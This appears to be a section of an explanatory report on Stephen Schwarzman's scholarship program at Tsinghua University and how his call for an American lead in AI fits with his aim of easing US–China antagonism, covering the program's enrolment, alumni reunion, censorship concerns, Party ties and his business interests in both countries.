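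The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Visa rules may explain only part of the fall, since other countries now offer better opportunities too. To the extent that visa rules are the cause, easier immigration could do as much for an American lead as another college of computing, at a much lower cost.

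## Whether an American lead fits with building bridges to China

China's rapid rise led Schwarzman to found the scholarship program and later to call for an American lead in AI. In 2013 he worried about how the West would react to that rise, and five years later he worried that the United States would fail to keep up. These concerns can conflict, because telling Americans that China is pulling ahead could feed the hostility he founded the program to prevent.

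### Graduates as interpreters

Schwarzman explained his reasoning most fully at a Chinese New Year gala in early 2014. According to Krasnove and Serwer (2014), in *Q&A with Blackstone CEO Stephen Schwarzman*, he said that middle-class incomes in the West had stagnated for 30 years. People had blamed first the banks and then the rich, and he expected them to blame China next, because it was "the winner of the global game". He predicted that China would hit back, and that trade wars or even military conflict could follow within 10 to 50 years. Tsinghua's president had asked him for an ordinary student exchange, which did not interest him. He wanted to bring future leaders to Beijing for a year so that they could go home and "interfere with this natural development of antagonism".

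In 2019 Schwarzman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he wanted graduates to be like interpreters, explaining China and the rest of the world to each other. This bridging role includes criticizing China. In his 2013 interview with Philanthropy Roundtable, he said graduates would tell China how others saw its actions. In Business Today's *China and the Global Economy*, he imagined them asking Chinese friends "What are you doing?" when China caused trouble abroad. He also saw it as their job to correct people at home if their own country reacted badly when China had done nothing wrong.

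His forecast was right except for the timing. The trade war began in 2018, four years after the gala. "I thought it would take longer," he told the *Chronicle* the following year. He said the same to Tully (2026) in *Blackstone's Steve Schwarzman built a program to teach young leaders about China*, and argued that the tension made the program more necessary.

However, he was describing hostility that comes from frustration and a search for someone to blame. Some disputes between the two countries, such as those over military technology, come from real differences of interest. Graduates who understand China well can correct misreadings of it, but they may also see more clearly why the two governments disagree.

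### The program after ten years

The program now takes about 150 students a year, fewer than the 200 Schwarzman first planned. According to Tully, 40 percent come from the United States, 20 percent from China and 40 percent from other countries, and the program accepts 2.5 percent of applicants from outside China. It has raised about $600 million from donors including the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and the philanthropic arms of BP, General Electric and Volkswagen. Students are 22 to 28 years old and spend ten months in Beijing. They take a compulsory yearlong course on China, which includes Mandarin for those who do not speak it, and travel to other cities to meet officials and executives.

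In April 2026 the program held its first global reunion, at Tsinghua. More than 1,000 alumni, partners and donors came, according to Schwarzman Scholars (2026). Tully wrote that about 1,300 alumni attended, but that is roughly how many people have ever completed the program. A Communist Party official responsible for education in Beijing spoke, and officials from China's education and foreign ministries attended. Schwarzman said the program "was built for this moment".

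It is too early to know whether the program has reduced antagonism. The oldest graduates are only in their mid-thirties, and Schwarzman told Tully that people would have to wait until the graduates reached middle age. The wait is reasonable for a program meant to train heads of government, though it means he spent heavily on an idea nobody could test for decades. Times Higher Education's *Have Schwarzman scholarships helped change views on China?* (2026) describes the program's aim as fostering a "more nuanced view" of the country, which is more modest than what he described in 2014.

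The program has become more valuable in one respect, because few Americans now study in China. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) reported that 1,749 American students received credit for study there in 2023–24, down from more than 11,600 a year before the pandemic. The US government has also suspended several of its own programs in mainland China, including Fulbright scholarships. The program's new American graduates, about 60 a year, therefore make up a larger share of the Americans who study there.

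But the same tension may keep graduates out of the jobs where they could do the most good. Ng cites a 2026 report that found a widespread belief that studying in China hurts the chances of getting a security clearance. The fear has some basis. ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019) reported that the FBI had questioned at least five Americans who had attended Yenching Academy, a similar program at Peking University, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had recruited them. If graduates avoid government because of such suspicion, they may explain China mainly to companies.

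A year may also be too short. Graduates know China better than most leaders do, but many will still depend on translators. Saad Siddiqui, an alumnus who wrote about his experience for prospective applicants, said the language classes were "far from enough" for students who wanted to improve seriously.

### What the college does on AI

The curriculum's three pillars are leadership, global affairs and China, not AI. Alumni ran sessions on emerging technologies at the reunion, but the college's clearest connection to AI is its dean, Xue Lan. He also heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI and chairs China's national expert committee on the subject, according to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) in Pekingnology, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy writing. In May 2026 he joined a discussion of AI's risks that Senator Bernie Sanders organized at the US Capitol.

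Xue shares some of Schwarzman's worries. In an interview with the Chinese state newspaper *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he said that the most concerning risk was losing control of AI. He wanted to avoid a stage at which AI improved itself without human engineers. In a speech that summer, he also said he hoped that China would become "a shaper of global technological development". He argued that the advantage would go to whoever combined computing power with good rules for data, adaptable organizations and public trust. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention.

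Schwarzman and Xue each want their own country to be strong in AI, and both warn about its dangers. Their example suggests that people on opposing sides can discuss the risks while still competing. It is weaker evidence that the program produces such people, because Xue was already an expert on AI governance and Sanders had reason to invite him regardless of his role at the college.

### How the two positions could fit

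Schwarzman does not explain in these interviews how an American lead over China fits with the aim of building bridges to it. Any argument that the two are compatible has to be inferred from separate remarks.

Countries can compete in research while cooperating against misuse. According to Beltran, Schwarzman said in Miami in February 2024 that countries and their leaders needed to come together on AI. He discussed proposals for an international body to oversee AI but did not endorse one. He warned that such a body would need the cooperation of major countries, because those that stayed out could "make a real mess elsewhere". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people in the West and in parts of China were "quite sympathetic to the whole concept of AI ethics" and to global cooperation.

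Seeking a lead over China while cooperating with it works best for the dangers Schwarzman talks about most. Criminals and rogue states that use AI threaten both governments, so each can want better technology than the other and still share warnings about attacks. This works less well for the war of machines he also imagined, in which the danger to each country is the other's army. The two governments could still agree on limits that protect both, but each would have to trust the other to keep them.

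Knowing a rival may also make conflict less likely. Schwarzman told Fridman that China runs more on personal relationships than on laws, so outsiders who want to change anything need to know who is connected to whom. If he is right, a network of former classmates could help the two sides understand each other in a crisis. The network would be useful whichever country had the better AI, and arguably more so if the competition were close.

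Schwarzman also blames Americans for America's position. He complained about low investment and poor schools, and did not accuse China of cheating. In the *Business Today* interview, he moved from American schools that do not teach computer science to China's growth, which he called "the biggest economic miracle that history has ever seen". People who accept his explanation have a reason to spend more at home but no reason to punish China. This is the most convincing way to reconcile the two positions, though it works only if listeners notice whom he blames.

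### Whether talk of a race makes cooperation harder

Many listeners may notice only that there is a race. Pascal and Hwang (2019) objected to this language in the *Foreign Policy* article *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. They argued that AI is a collection of methods with many uses, so it is unclear what winning would mean. They also thought that countries in a race would be less willing to share data and software, even for common goals such as disaster relief. Brookings similarly argued that year that if each country treats the other's progress as its own loss, neither has much reason to coordinate or learn from the other.

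Schwarzman did speak of a "global race" on the podcast, so the criticism applies to his words. It applies less to his position, because Pascal and Hwang themselves called American leadership in AI "imperative" and, like him, wanted a mixture of competition and cooperation. They took leadership to mean helping to set rules and spread the benefits as well as having superior technology. The disagreement is mostly about language, but language can matter a great deal when a famous donor talks to members of Congress who are deciding how to treat China.

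Seven years of such talk have not made cooperation impossible. Pekingnology reported that the two governments were planning talks on AI safety for September 2026, the first devoted to the subject since Trump returned to office. Keeping an agreement is harder than agreeing to talk, however. Brookings noted that the two presidents agreed in 2015 not to support cyberspying for commercial gain, and that within a few years there were reports that China had resumed it. The race may have weakened the trust that any agreement would need more than it has prevented discussion.

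### Tsinghua's links to the Chinese state and military

A second objection concerns Tsinghua itself, one of China's leading centers of AI research, which Tully mentions is known as "the MIT of China". The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party for the US Congress, included Tsinghua among military-linked universities when it questioned Harvard about research partnerships. It separately described closing joint programs between American and Chinese universities as a long-term objective. The committee addressed these demands to American universities, not to Schwarzman Scholars, but someone who accepts its reasoning could ask why Schwarzman would support Tsinghua at all if he wants America to lead in AI.

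Supporting an American lead may be compatible with building bridges to China partly because of what Schwarzman's program in Beijing does. It teaches global affairs, with visiting professors from universities around the world, and does not fund AI laboratories. Only about 30 of its students each year are Chinese, while American universities enrolled 265,919 Chinese students in 2024–25, according to Ng. If educating Chinese students helps a rival, the American universities that Schwarzman wants to strengthen do far more of it than his program does.

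But he hoped to improve Tsinghua. In 2013 he noted that China's top two universities ranked only about 50th to 60th in the world, and he wanted the program to attract excellent students and bring Chinese education closer to a Western model. Times Higher Education now ranks Tsinghua 12th. A program of 150 students could not have contributed much to that rise, but it has added to the university's prestige, which helps it recruit scientists.

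Knowledge also flows out of China. Sophia Lugo studied microbiology at Harvard, where she found that most of her professors did not know how Chinese biotechnology companies worked. She visited the gene-sequencing company BGI on a program trip to Shenzhen, later interned there, and now runs her own biotechnology company. This is only one case, and it comes from a favorable article, but it shows how the program can directly serve American competitiveness, since a country that wants to stay ahead needs people who know what its rival is doing.

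### Speaking freely in Beijing

Critics raised concerns about censorship as soon as Schwarzman announced the program. He replied that its courses would have academic integrity and independence. Siddiqui's account largely supports him. He wrote that "pretty much anything goes" in classes and in the college, and that friends had written theses on controversial subjects such as Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. But he had heard of students who were told to change the wording of their thesis titles, and he was unsure exactly where the limits were. Such uncertainty can make people censor themselves, especially Chinese students, who will go on living under the government they are discussing.

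The Communist Party also takes an interest in the program. Its United Front, which tries to win influence over people outside the party, sent a senior representative to the program's admissions seminar in 2015, according to the journalist Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian. She also wrote that the United Front considered the founding dean, David Daokui Li, an especially reliable ally. Her reporting does not show that the party controls what students learn. Party officials have a role at every major Chinese university, and students could hardly meet China's leaders without the party's consent.

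The greater risk may be what people connected to the program say publicly. In *People's Daily*, Xue praised Xi Jinping's approach to AI governance and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present. An official adviser in China could not easily say anything else in that newspaper. Students can learn from him how the Chinese government thinks, but they need other teachers to tell them what is wrong with that thinking, and the visiting professors can do so. According to Schwarzman Scholars, the main speaker at the 2026 graduation was Graham Allison of Harvard, who is known for warning of war between a rising power and an established one.

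Graduates can speak more freely after they leave, though those who want to work in China or keep their contacts there have reason to be careful. Schwarzman expects graduates to criticize China to their Chinese friends. Private criticism may be more effective than public criticism, but it is much harder for anyone outside the program to see.

### Schwarzman's interests in both countries

Schwarzman has similar reasons to be careful, because he has worked with both governments and made money in both countries. He told Tully that when Blackstone went public in 2007, China's sovereign wealth fund wanted $3 billion of a planned $4 billion offering, so the firm expanded it to $7 billion. The fund took 9.9 percent of the company and had sold its shares by early 2018, but it still invested in Blackstone's funds a year later. Caixin's *Blackstone CEO Discusses How to Bring Beijing and Washington Together*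 (2019) also listed holdings in a Chinese maker of flu medicine and a maker of orthopedic implants.

Schwarzman acted as a go-between during Trump's first term. In January 2017 he conveyed Trump's views on China to Xi in Davos, and in 2018 he met China's chief trade negotiator, Liu He, at least twice. That October, the month in which MIT announced his gift, he told China's vice president in Beijing that Trump and Xi might be able to meet at a summit in Argentina. They did meet, and Trump delayed a tariff increase for 90 days. These accounts come from Schwarzman's own memoir. They show that he was trying to calm relations with China while paying to help the United States compete with it, but not that the Argentina meeting depended on him.

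Blackstone now has far more at stake in AI than it did then. Besides its data centers, it is investing in semiconductors, energy production and AI services, according to Stenlund's *Blackstone går all in på AI* (2026). In May 2026 it agreed to set up an AI computing company with Google and put in $5 billion of initial equity, according to 中金在线's *资管巨头黑石总裁Jon Gray：我们正在加大对AI全生态链的投资* (2026).

Some people saw a business motive in the scholarships from the beginning. A dissident in Beijing speculated in 2013 that Schwarzman wanted to please officials who could help Blackstone. Bradsher, in *$300 Million Scholarship for Study in China Signals a New Focus*, noted that most of the companies backing the program were Western and had interests in China. Good relations with Beijing help such companies, and high American spending on AI helps Blackstone, so Schwarzman has a financial reason to want both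 competition in AI and peace with China.

His business interests do not show that he holds either view for money. He gave away large sums for both causes, and the MIT gift came before Blackstone's biggest investments in AI. But those interests do give him a reason to avoid saying what he would do if the two aims conflicted. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked him in 2019 about the trade war and whether Trump had stirred up ill feeling toward China, he declined to comment. He had good reason to stay silent, both as someone the two governments trusted to carry messages and as an investor with business in both countries.
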